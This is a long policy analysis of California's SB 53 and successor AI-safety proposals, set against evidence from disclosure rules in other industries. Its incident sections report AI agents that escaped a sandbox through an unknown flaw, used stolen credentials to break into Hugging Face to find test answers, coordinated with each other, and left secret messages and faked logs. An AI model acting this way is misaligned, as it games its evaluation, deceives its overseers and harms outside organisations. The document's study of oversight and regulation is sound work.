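New York City seldom noticed possible violations of its AI hiring law. In December 2025 the State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the right department. The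 city agreed to most of the recommended changes, and its consumer protection agency has since gained money and staff and become more aggressive in general, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). The figures from 2023 may therefore be out of date.

### Does disclosure need a legal limit behind it?

| Disclosure rule | Did a legal limit already apply? | Who produced the information? | Best evidence of an effect |
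|---|---|---|---|
| US mine-safety records | Yes, federal safety standards | Government inspectors | Injuries down 13% |
| Los Angeles restaurant grades | Yes, hygiene rules | County inspectors | Scores up about 5%; effect on illness unproven |
| Fracking disclosures | Partly | Companies, though public agencies measured much of the water | Pollution down 9% to 14% |
| US power plants' greenhouse gases | No federal limit on existing plants | Companies | Emission rates down 7% |
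| US Toxics Release Inventory | For some chemicals | Companies | Unclear |
| UK slavery statements | Yes, but hard to enforce abroad | Companies | None measured |
| New York hiring-tool audits | Yes, discrimination law | Auditors hired by employers | 18 of 391 employers posted an audit |

The fracking and power-plant results suggest that disclosure can be useful even without a legal limit. The hiring-tool law suggests that adding a limit can make disclosure worse, because a company that produces its own evidence then has more reason to hide it. Mine owners couldn't easily hide their citations, because inspectors wrote them.

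But these results don't support relying on disclosure for every kind of danger. Fracking companies handled their wastewater more carefully, but they mostly kept drilling, and the number of new wells fell only slightly. Disclosure seems better at getting companies to take more care with a profitable activity than at getting them to give it up. However, an AI developer may need to hold back a dangerous model completely until it has safeguards that work.

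A disclosure rule for AI would have to work far better than disclosure did in these industries to replace a strict limit on risk. The imaginary model Heron might raise the yearly chance of an attack by as much as one percentage point. If disclosure reduced that increase by 13%, as it reduced injuries in mines, 0.87 points would remain. A fixed limit of 0.1 points would require a tenfold cut. The 13% is only an illustration, since there is no particular reason to expect the same percentage in AI.

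### What the more effective rules had in common

The mining and restaurant rules used measures that people could compare, such as citation counts for investors and letter grades for diners. British companies wrote about slavery in whatever form they liked, so readers had little to compare.

A simple measure can mislead, however. Ho and colleagues mention research that found report cards on heart surgery did more harm than good because hospitals became more selective about their patients. An AI developer could similarly choose easier tests to get a good safety score.

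For disclosure to change a company's conduct, someone also has to be able to act on the information. Diners could eat elsewhere and investors could sell. People living near fracking wells had fewer options, but they knew the operator's name and the well's exact location, and local newspapers and campaigners helped them use this information. A job applicant in New York usually couldn't find the bias audit, and someone who needs a job may not be able to turn one down because of the bias ratio an audit reports.

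Accuracy also mattered, and the most trustworthy information came from people the company hadn't chosen. County staff graded the restaurants and federal staff inspected the mines. This fits Bommasani and colleagues' case for independent verification.

The fracking rules met these conditions only in part. Companies could keep some chemicals secret, and they didn't have to report pollution on their forms. The improvement came mostly from better wastewater handling, which the forms didn't cover. An active audience can apparently make up for a poor measure, as long as people know whom to blame. It also helped that researchers could check the water themselves.

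### Would the same pressure work on AI developers?

Catastrophic AI risk doesn't meet these conditions well. Developers choose their own tests, thresholds and baselines, so their reports are harder to compare than restaurant grades.

A bigger problem is that the customers who could act on an AI company's disclosures have little reason to. Diners have good reason to heed a C hygiene grade in a restaurant's window because they may get ill themselves. But a drug company that buys access to Heron gets the full benefit of its biological skill and bears only a tiny share of the risk of an epidemic. Most of the people who would die in an epidemic aren't Heron's customers, so they can't boycott it. Unlike people who live near a fracking well, they also can't see the danger growing nearby.

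Investors have more influence, and the mining study suggests that they pay more attention to safety information in financial reports than on an obscure website. This could matter as developers sell shares to the public. But shareholders can't lose more than they invested. If a company worth $500 billion caused $5 trillion in damage, its shareholders would lose at most a tenth of that, even if a court held the company responsible for all of it. So investors might respond more to an ordinary scandal or the threat of new regulation than to a small chance of catastrophe.

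Employees and legislators are probably the most promising audiences for AI disclosures. Skilled AI researchers can understand a technical report and are hard to replace, so a company may worry about losing them. The studies here offer little evidence on whether that worry changes companies' conduct. Legislators can respond to disclosures by setting a limit, and companies may behave better to avoid one, as some fracking companies probably did. This works only if companies believe a limit might pass.

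Accuracy is the easiest condition to improve by law. The audits that Illinois will require are a start, although developers will choose and pay their auditors, as employers do in New York City. An auditor can check a developer's reports against its internal records. Checking whether the model is safe is harder, because an auditor can't measure its risk by taking samples, as a scientist can measure pollution in a river.

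Disasters are rare in mining too, with five between 2000 and 2014 by one count, but citations and injuries are common enough to compare. AI companies could publish comparable figures on less serious failures, such as how often outsiders get past a model's safeguards or how often a model evades monitoring in tests. Counting violations, however, requires agreed safety standards, which California's law doesn't set. Even in mining, the evidence on citations and injuries doesn't show whether disclosure prevented another disaster like the one at Upper Big Branch.

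AI catastrophes will be too rare to show whether a transparency law works. Researchers still disagree about whether restaurant grades reduced foodborne illness in Los Angeles, even though it averaged 213 hospital admissions a year for salmonella in the late 1990s. Anyone evaluating California's law will have to look at how companies changed their tests, safeguards and release decisions, and much of that evidence is in the companies' own files.

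## Can a transparency law restrain a developer whose own thresholds are weak?

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, so there is now almost a year of events against which to test its critics' main objection. The objection goes like this:

1. The act penalises a large developer for failing to publish required documents, for misleading people about catastrophic risk, and for breaking its own safety framework.
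2. The developer writes that framework and can rewrite it.
3. No official can reject a framework for accepting too much risk.
4. A developer can therefore obey the act completely while remaining dangerous.

Tyler Johnston founded the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' safety promises. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) quotes his summary of the act's requirements for a company: "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice", change it as needed, and don't violate it or lie about it.

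xAI had a threshold weak enough to illustrate the point. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, recounts that xAI's August 2025 framework barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which came in just under the limit at 49%. SB 53 wasn't yet in force, but a company with that threshold could release the same model today without breaking its framework.

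The first three steps hold up well against the statutes, so the conclusion follows. New York's new office can demand further reports and Illinois's auditors will check compliance, but neither can reject a framework for tolerating too much risk. A developer would violate SB 53 by omitting one of its ten required topics, but probably not by covering all ten with weak commitments. Supporters of the act mostly reply that publishing even a weak framework exposes a company to several kinds of pressure.

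### What an enforceable promise is worth

A large developer's published promises now have legal force in California. In 2025, a week after xAI published its limit on lying, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which exceeded that limit with a score of 71.9%. According to Gallagher, xAI justified this by saying the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. California then had no law that made xAI keep such a promise. If a large developer did the same thing today, the attorney general could take it to court.

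The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *AI at the Frontier* (2025) called this a high ceiling that would probably encourage compliance. It would be high for most businesses, but Gallagher puts Anthropic's revenue in early 2026 at close to $20 billion a year, or $1 million every 26 minutes. If a court counted each day of a year-long breach as a separate violation, the maximum would be $365 million, or about 1.8% of that revenue. A penalty of that size might influence the company's decisions, but the act doesn't specify whether a court may count violations this way.

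A public lawsuit might worry a company more than the fine. But to win, the attorney general would have to show what the company had promised, and the first serious allegation under SB 53 depended on that.

In early February 2026, OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* describes it as the first launch that OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity, although the company lacked definitive evidence that the model had reached that threshold. For such models, OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, prescribes safeguards against misalignment, in which a model works against its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving the developer or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards and had therefore broken SB 53.

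OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said the safeguards were necessary only when a model combined high hacking ability with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work alone for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex hadn't shown such autonomy. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified it in the system card. It also admitted having no definitive test of long-range autonomy, so it had relied on indirect tests and its staff's judgment.

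Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and saw no ambiguity. Gallagher reports that Mowshowitz and Steven Adler came to the same conclusion. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it couldn't confirm or deny an investigation. The office doesn't appear to have announced any finding on the allegation since.

OpenAI may have been right about what its promise meant, but a promise doesn't restrain a company much if the company can wait until the day it releases the model to explain it. A requirement for precise wording, like the one in the vetoed SB 1047, would have made this dispute easier to settle.

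A similar argument broke out in July, after OpenAI's models attacked another company. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a "Critical" level, at which the company promises to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* (Nolan, 2026) quotes several experts who think the models had reached that level. OpenAI didn't answer Fortune's questions about this. Under one reading of the definition, a model must find unknown software flaws "of all severity levels", and nobody outside the company knew whether the flaws in the attack were severe enough.

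### Thin frameworks and visible retreats

A company can limit its enforceable promises by making fewer of them. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy the act. Gallagher describes it as much thinner than Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards. When, in February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it was apparently changing a document it had never offered to comply with the law.

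SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk still covers Anthropic's longer policy, because the ban applies beyond the compliance framework. Anthropic therefore can't lie about what the longer policy achieves, but it can honestly change its mind.

Supporters of disclosure can fairly say that outsiders noticed these changes. The Midas Project tracks them on a public dashboard. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The prospect of criticism didn't prevent those four retreats. It may have prevented others, but that is hard to confirm because a company that drops a plan for fear of bad press leaves no public trace of it.

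Enforceability can also make a company's judgment worse. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result. But a strict promise gives a company a reason to interpret its own test results favorably, and legal penalties strengthen that reason. The company can also escape the pressure by writing a weaker promise. If someone else set the threshold, the company couldn't weaken it, but would still have a reason to interpret its results favorably.

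Google may have published a required report late in February. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report whenever it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, as the law firm O'Melveny explains. On February 12, Google released an update to Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google told the Midas Project that the update ran on the older model, whose safety evaluations still applied, and later added that it had done extra evaluations. A week after the update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own documentation. Gallagher suspects that the update had been running on this new model all along. If so, and if the model was above the compute threshold, Google's report was seven days late, but an outsider can't easily establish either condition.

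### Did the state hear about the incidents of 2026?

SB 53's incident reports are meant to inform officials of dangers that a company might prefer to keep quiet. In the summer of 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into outside computer systems.

The best-known case began as a test of hacking ability at OpenAI. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from attacking computers and put the models in a sandbox, an isolated environment without internet access. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the one service that connected the sandbox to outside software libraries. They then reached the internet and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to look for the answers to the test. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, about 1,200 agents found a message board that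 agents were using to communicate, and 700 joined the attack.

An official from the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told legislators on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain why this was at least arguable. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require death, injury or enormous damage, and the attack caused none of these. The fourth covers deception by a model, with three conditions that all have to be true:

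- **The model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring.** In July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had hidden what they were doing. METR's investigation, published in late August, found that they had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, so this condition now looks easier to meet.
- **It happened outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.** KQED reads the exclusion as covering OpenAI's test. Arnold and Llerena read it more narrowly, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking and not deception. Their reading fits the words of the act better.
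- **It showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.** Arnold and Llerena think this is the hardest to satisfy, since a break-in that hurt nobody is a long way from 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

The state gave its view before METR's findings came out. The findings strengthen the case for a report, but the third condition might still not be met. The requirement is awkwardly circular because officials would often need to see a report to judge whether the company had to file it.

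Here is how the public learned of the incidents:

| Incident | How it came to light |
|---|---|
| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the attack and announced it on July 16. OpenAI said on July 21 that its models were responsible. |
| An unreleased OpenAI model escaped its sandbox and posted on GitHub, a site for sharing code | OpenAI disclosed it in July |
| OpenAI agents hijacked a German website in May | Reuters reported it months later |
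| Anthropic and Meta models gained access to outside organisations' systems | The companies disclosed them |
| OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing | OpenAI told the attorney general's office, which published the figure in a lawsuit |

Mission Local found that SB 53 also didn't cover the incidents at Anthropic and Meta or the one involving the German website. Developers may have filed reports about other events, but the reports are confidential, and the state's first yearly summary isn't due until 2027. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

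A mandatory report might not have told people much more. OpenAI voluntarily announced its role within five days of Hugging Face's statement, while SB 53 gives a company 15 days and requires it to report only to the state. OpenAI also gave more detail than the law requires. Arnold and Llerena note that a report needs to contain little beyond the date and a short summary.

Voluntary disclosure depends on what a company is willing to reveal. OpenAI limited the outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research to 18 days of events, from June 26 to July 13, although it acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. The investigators agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how serious its security failures were or how well it had responded. An official investigating the incident would want to know all of that. A developer that has disclosed nothing may have had no incidents,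 or may have kept them quiet.

### When other laws do the work

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued OpenAI on November 16 (Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, 2026).

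The California Attorney General's Office alleges in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI misled the public about how closely it monitored its experimental models and how well it had isolated them. The office also accuses OpenAI of failing to follow its own internal policies and of answering subpoenas with little more than public information and a few dozen redacted messages. No court has yet tested these allegations.

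The complaint's title page cites California's unfair competition law and a public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. SB 53 could still matter, because the unfair competition law covers unlawful business practices, so a breach of another statute can support a claim. But the state is asking for a court order as well as penalties, and SB 53 doesn't expressly allow a court to order a developer to change how it tests or releases models. Older, more general laws may therefore restrain an AI developer more than SB 53 does.

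This weakens the third step of the critics' argument a little. No official can reject a weak framework, but complying with SB 53 doesn't protect a company from every other law. But those laws are slow, and a court applying them has to decide what counts as dangerous without any AI-specific standard. When OpenAI wanted to restructure in 2025, the attorney general used the office's oversight of charitable assets to secure a concession that "safety will be prioritized" (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). The office couldn't use the same method on a developer that had never been a charity.

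Published frameworks may also help people who sue for negligence, who have to show that a company failed to take reasonable care. American courts often accept a company's own safety rules, or its rivals' practices, as evidence of what reasonable care required. Suppose the imaginary model Heron improves until it can guide a beginner through making a virus, and its developer sells it anyway. If four other developers have promised in their frameworks not to release such a model, a victim's lawyers could cite those promises as evidence of negligence.

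If all five frameworks are lax, the comparison helps the defendant, but not conclusively, because a whole industry can be careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held a tugboat owner liable for cargo lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios, even though few tug companies supplied them.

Negligence suits are limited as a defence against catastrophe because somebody has to suffer harm first. The developer might also be unable to pay. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed in November against five AI developers, cites a warning in Anthropic's share-offering documents that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

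The same complaint shows how companies' statements can be used against them. The plaintiffs quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at about 25%, and a Google DeepMind paper that discusses harms severe enough to "permanently destroy humanity". They want a court to stop the companies, and nobody knows whether they will succeed. But most of these quotations come from interviews, blogs and research papers, so we can learn little from the suit about what compulsory disclosure adds. The suit may even lead companies to publish less about their worries.

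### Employees as a check

An employee can see things that no published framework reveals, such as a skipped test or a result that a manager ignored. If a company complies with its own weak threshold, the employee may have no breach to report. But SB 53 also covers reports of a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, so in principle an employee could warn the state about a company that was following its own rules.

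In practice, the protection is narrow. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments reduced the number of eligible people and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. According to the text from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the act protects eligible employees who tell officials or certain people inside the company, but not those who tell journalists or outside evaluators such as METR. *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (Regulatory Oversight, 2025) reports that an employee who wins a case under the act can get a court order and legal fees but no damages.

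The gap for outside evaluators became a practical problem in October 2026, when OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both accounts, but OpenAI hasn't published enough detail for an outsider to choose between them.

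Chan's account doesn't mention a claim under SB 53, so the dispute isn't a test of the act in court, but it does suggest a possible limit to the act's protection. As safety researchers, the three may well have been the kind of employees the act covers. But if the dispute was over their talking to METR, the act wouldn't obviously protect them. It might have if they had taken the same concerns to the attorney general.

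Keeping the list short makes sense because a company has real secrets, and an official is more likely to protect them than a journalist is. Evaluators are a harder case because the company has already given them access, and they can understand the evidence better than most officials. The three researchers also feared that OpenAI's messages about their dismissal had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety. If they are right, OpenAI has weakened this check, whatever its reason for firing them.

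### Did the law fail?

Blaming SB 53 for the attack on Hugging Face would be misplaced, because the act was not designed to stop attacks like it. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier version described a "light-touch approach" that relied on transparency to make the largest developers safe and accountable. The act requires a developer to build a secure sandbox only if the developer's own framework promises one.

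Supporters such as Singer and colleagues would judge the act by whether it produces evidence for better rules. By that standard, the incident-reporting duty did badly in 2026, when hundreds of AI agents attacked another company and state officials concluded that the developer didn't have to report it. The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the act "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is reasonable as a general rule, but it would be odd to exclude this incident deliberately.

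The fault is in the definition of an incident, which legislators narrowed in 2025. They could fix that definition without setting any limit on risk. Senator Wiener told KQED in July that SB 53 was still a strong law. In September he told Mission Local that the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the attack. He may be right, since SB 1047's definition of a safety incident included a model acting autonomously when no user had asked it to. But the behaviour also had to demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm, so lawyers could have had much the same argument about SB 1047.

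The duty to publish frameworks has done somewhat better. The Midas Project could compare OpenAI's conduct with its promises only because OpenAI had published a framework. But OpenAI had been doing so voluntarily since 2023, so the act's contribution was to make the alleged breach a possible legal violation as well as an embarrassment. The attack seems to have changed more minds than any document filed under the act. By late August OpenAI was asking California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

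Better incident reporting would help officials learn about danger sooner, but it wouldn't let them act against a developer with weak thresholds. Even if OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face attack on the day it found out, SB 53 would not have given the state the power to stop the next test.

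## What rules lie between disclosure alone and fixed limits?

A state can gain the power to stop a dangerous test or release without first writing an acceptable level of risk into law. Officials could reject a developer's thresholds, outside experts could check them, or the law could require an agency to approve each model. An agency could also set a limit and revise it as the evidence changes. These designs differ in who sets the acceptable level of risk, when they set it, what evidence they use, and what happens when a developer exceeds it.

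An agency can change an **adjustable limit** without a new statute. A **case-by-case power** lets an agency act against a particular model or developer without setting a general level for everyone. Developers can plan most easily around a fixed limit, but it is the slowest to correct. Officials can use a case-by-case power quickly, but nobody knows in advance exactly when they will.

### Europe lets developers propose the level

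The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk. They can show compliance by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it that summer, but developers that don't sign must still assess and reduce the risk.

For each serious risk, such as biological weapons or loss of control, the Code requires signatories to define risk tiers "in terms of model capabilities". The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model hasn't reached. Signatories must justify how the tiers keep risk acceptable and leave a safety margin for errors in their assessments. They may continue developing, selling or using a model only if they determine that its risks are acceptable. Otherwise they must fix the problem first, which may mean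 restricting or recalling the model.

This goes further than SB 53. A European signatory also chooses its own threshold, but it has to stop when the risk is too high by its own criteria.

The Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself and, after an evaluation has raised serious concern, request that the developer reduce a risk. It can also request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that doesn't comply can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the imaginary company behind Heron, which has $2 billion in revenue, 3% is $60 million, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation.

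So Europe combines developer-set thresholds with case-by-case powers. If Heron's developer sets its tier at the point where the model can guide a beginner through every step, the Office can ask why helping a trained biologist is acceptable. But it can't cite a numerical limit that Heron exceeds, because the Code doesn't contain one.

Martino Lena therefore has a fair complaint that the Office enforces definitions of safety that come partly from the companies. But the Office also sees how several companies judge the same danger, so it can ask the one with the loosest tier to explain the difference. Over time, that could produce something like a common standard without new legislation. That depends on officials being willing to reject a large company's justification, a power they have had for only a few months.

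### California's private verifiers

In September 2026 Governor Newsom signed two laws on outside assessment of AI models. SB 813 sets up a system of independent verification organisations, which can assess models for safety and risk. AB 1405 creates a state registry for AI auditors, who assess whether models comply with state law, and sets standards for the auditors' independence. A verifier could find the promises made by Heron's developer too weak even if an auditor had confirmed that the developer kept them.

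Neither law seems to require frontier developers to hire a verifier. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26*, which Newsom issued on September 18, describes verifiers as reviewing models and making recommendations. It also tells officials to study whether large developers should be required to have their frameworks, reports and risk assessments verified. That study would be pointless if the law already required verification.

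Such a system also takes time to build. Under the order, the Government Operations Agency has until May 1, 2027 to publish the criteria that verification organisations must meet. A second deadline, December 1, 2027, apparently concerns the auditors' registry. Developers may release several generations of models before the first organisation is certified.

Under one option between disclosure alone and fixed limits, the private organisation that verifies developers' compliance would also decide which standards were adequate. Specialists can revise a technical standard much faster than a legislature can, and several organisations could try different methods. But if developers choose and pay their verifiers, they have a reason to choose lenient ones, and verifiers have a reason to be lenient to attract clients. Credit rating agencies had the same problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when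 the banks that issued risky mortgage securities also paid for their ratings.

Certification could discourage verifiers from approving everything, since they would risk losing their certificates. But the state would need enough expertise to notice lax verification, and then it might as well do some of the checking itself. Assigning verifiers to companies would be simpler, and California legislators have since proposed doing so.

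### Approval before release

A stricter option is to regulate AI the way medicines are regulated. A drug company must test its product and can't sell it until a regulator has reviewed the results and approved it. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) calls this approval regulation and defines it as compulsory testing combined with a veto. The 2023 US executive order on AI made some developers report test results to the government, but it wasn't approval regulation because officials couldn't use the results to refuse a release.

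The veto affects a company's behaviour long before officials use it. Regulators usually want more evidence of safety than the company would gather on its own, so the company runs more tests. Drug companies also earn more from new products than old ones, so even a profitable company has reason to stay on good terms with the regulators who will judge its next drug. An AI developer that releases several models a year would be in much the same position.

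Requiring approval puts the burden of proof on the developer, so the wide range in Heron's risk estimate would count against release. The regulator can base its decision on this model's test results, without a numerical limit.

But Carpenter and Ezell find that AI lacks many of the conditions that make approval work for medicines. One is a stable product. A molecule stays the same after approval, and results from thousands of patients all concern the same drug. An AI developer can change a model's behaviour by training it a little more or connecting it to new software tools, so somebody has to decide which changes make it a new model. Strict rules would send every small update back to the regulator, and loose ones would let a company win approval for a safe version and sell a different one.

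Approval before release also comes too late for some dangers. A drug that fails its trials rarely hurts anyone afterwards, but an unreleased AI model can do harm, because thieves may copy it or it may escape a test, as OpenAI's models did in 2026. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether developers should need permission earlier, before a large training run or before operating a big data centre. The regulator would then have to judge a model that doesn't exist yet, and would again have to rely on something like computation.

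The evidence is also weaker for AI than for drugs. Drug regulators know that new medicines often damage the liver, and they know how to measure the damage. Nobody has a comparable list of AI's likely harms and how to measure them. Red-teaming, like the stress tests that regulators run on banks, tends to cover only the disasters that people have already imagined. Stress tests before 2008 didn't include a fall in house prices severe enough to reveal the coming crisis.

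Finally, a regulator has to see what companies are doing. American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and banks report hundreds or thousands of indicators to them every quarter. AI developers reveal much less. Even after decades of practice, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) struggles to make companies finish the studies they must do after a drug is approved. For drugs it approved in 2008, companies had completed 26 of 85 such studies five years later.

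Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of approval for AI, and expect that better tests and experience with lighter rules could solve some of these problems. Some conditions already look favourable. Few companies can afford to train a frontier model, and the owners of large data centres may be able to detect big training runs that a developer hasn't reported. An agency that reviewed a few dozen models a year would need far fewer than 60,000 examiners.

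Delay may be harder to avoid. If a model stays competitive for nine months and approval takes three, the developer loses a third of the time it has to sell the model. Reviewers could save some of that time by starting during training, if they already know the company and have access to its systems.

### How California's governor changed course

By September 2026, the attack on Hugging Face had made Newsom more willing to consider powers that he had once rejected. His executive order told officials to report by November 16 on four possible changes to the law:

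- placing verification organisations inside the laboratories of all large developers;
- having outsiders verify the documents that developers file;
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, with outsiders regularly checking that it works;
- redefining critical safety incidents to cover the recent losses of control.

Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, noted that Newsom's order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier, including the kill switch. The order imposed no requirements on developers. A governor can speed up state agencies and ask for advice, but only the legislature could give California these powers.

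The advice, published as a report on November 18, went further than the four questions. A group that included the AI researcher Gillian Hadfield, the former White House science official Alondra Nelson and the Stanford professor Rob Reich advised on it. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the report recommended that "the state, not companies themselves" should set baseline standards. Independent testing would continue through training, development and release. The state could cap recursive self-improvement and, in an emergency, order an immediate shutdown.

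This reverses the central choice in SB 53, which let developers set the thresholds. Newsom's office pointed to dozens of incidents in which models had escaped from test environments or attacked outside systems, and to companies' efforts to have AI build its own successors. Newsom didn't say that disclosure had already produced the evidence for particular limits.

Newsom leaves office in January 2027. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has pledged to move quickly on the recommendations, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

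### AB 1: evaluators inside the company and emergency orders

Legislators introduced two bills on December 7 that would carry out much of the report. Attorney General Rob Bonta, who is suing OpenAI, is sponsoring both. The first, AB 1 (the ASSURE Act), would rewrite SB 53. Mowshowitz describes it as SB 53 with embedded evaluators and "actual enforcement".

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), or AB 1, would cover more models than SB 53 because it lowers the threshold for a frontier model from 10^26 operations to 10^25. That should bring in many of the Claude models that SB 53 apparently misses. AB 1's strictest duties would fall on developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development. SB 53 uses revenue instead, so a well-funded laboratory with no products can escape most of its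 duties. Both numbers in AB 1 determine which models and developers its rules apply to.

The bill would also fix the definition of an incident so that it covers losses of control like those in the summer of 2026. Developers would have 24 hours to report them, or one hour if lives were at imminent risk.

Two other parts of the bill go beyond disclosure. Developers would have to assess a model for catastrophic risk, which includes recursive self-improvement, before using it internally as well as before releasing it. Newsweek reports that they would also have to address severe threats. That duty comes with no numerical limit, so although legislators would decide which dangers matter, someone else would have to judge whether a company had done enough about them.

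The state would assign evaluators to work inside large developers, so developers couldn't choose lenient ones. The Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders to contain a critical safety incident or make a company disclose information about one. It could suspend a model's training, use or release. These case-by-case powers would fill the gap that the Hugging Face attack exposed. If Heron escaped from a test, officials could stop the next test that same day.

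An emergency power is much less useful against a danger that has not yet caused an incident. Suppose Heron's developer releases it with weak safeguards and nobody has misused it yet. The evaluators might object, but officials would have to decide whether a worrying test result justified an emergency order. Bauer-Kahan told Newsweek that the bill would let the government shut models down "if the risks are too high". It would be better to define "too high" before the first emergency.

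Companies can reasonably worry about giving one agency so much discretion. An official might stop a harmless model after an alarming news story, and the developer could lose a lot of money before a court ruled on the order. But officials may be more likely to make the opposite mistake and fail to stop a dangerous model. Suspending the main product of one of the state's largest companies takes confidence, and the Office of Emergency Services has more experience with wildfires and earthquakes than with AI. Embedded evaluators help with both problems, since officials could consult someone who had watched the model for months. AB 1 also has a section on a California Frontier AI Preparedness Center, which may add expertise.

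Evaluators who share an office with a company's staff may come to see things the company's way. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long faced the same risk with the inspectors it stations at American nuclear plants, so it moves them to different plants after some years. California could rotate evaluators between companies in the same way, if it can find enough qualified people.

Finding ten evaluators who understand frontier models and don't want to work for a frontier developer is harder than paying them. At an illustrative $400,000 each, they would cost $4 million a year. That is 4% of research spending for the smallest developer that the strictest duties cover, and 0.4% for one that spends $1 billion.

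### SB 27: a limit on the pace of research

The second bill, SB 27 (the Keeping Human Control of AI Act), is more aggressive. It would restrict how fast the largest developers can improve their models, even if no one has shown that a particular model is dangerous. Lifland and colleagues, who support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors, describe two restrictions that would begin on April 1, 2027.

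The first rule is a cap on the share of a developer's computing that goes into frontier research and development, which includes training, experiments and AI agents that do research. Suppose a developer devotes 70% of its computing to research and the cap is 40%. It must immediately cut its research computing by about 43%. But because the cap applies to a share, the permitted amount grows with the developer's total computing. If that total triples each year, research computing will return to its old level in about six months, as long as customers and safety work can use the other 60%.

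The second restriction is a waiting period. For some time after last changing a frontier model's weights, a developer may not use the model to automate AI research. It may still test the model, sell access to it, use it for safety and security, or train it further, though further training restarts the wait. The wait is meant to slow the loop in which each model helps build the next. If a new model could design its successor in one month, a three-month wait would lengthen that cycle to four months, unless older models could do the work nearly as well.

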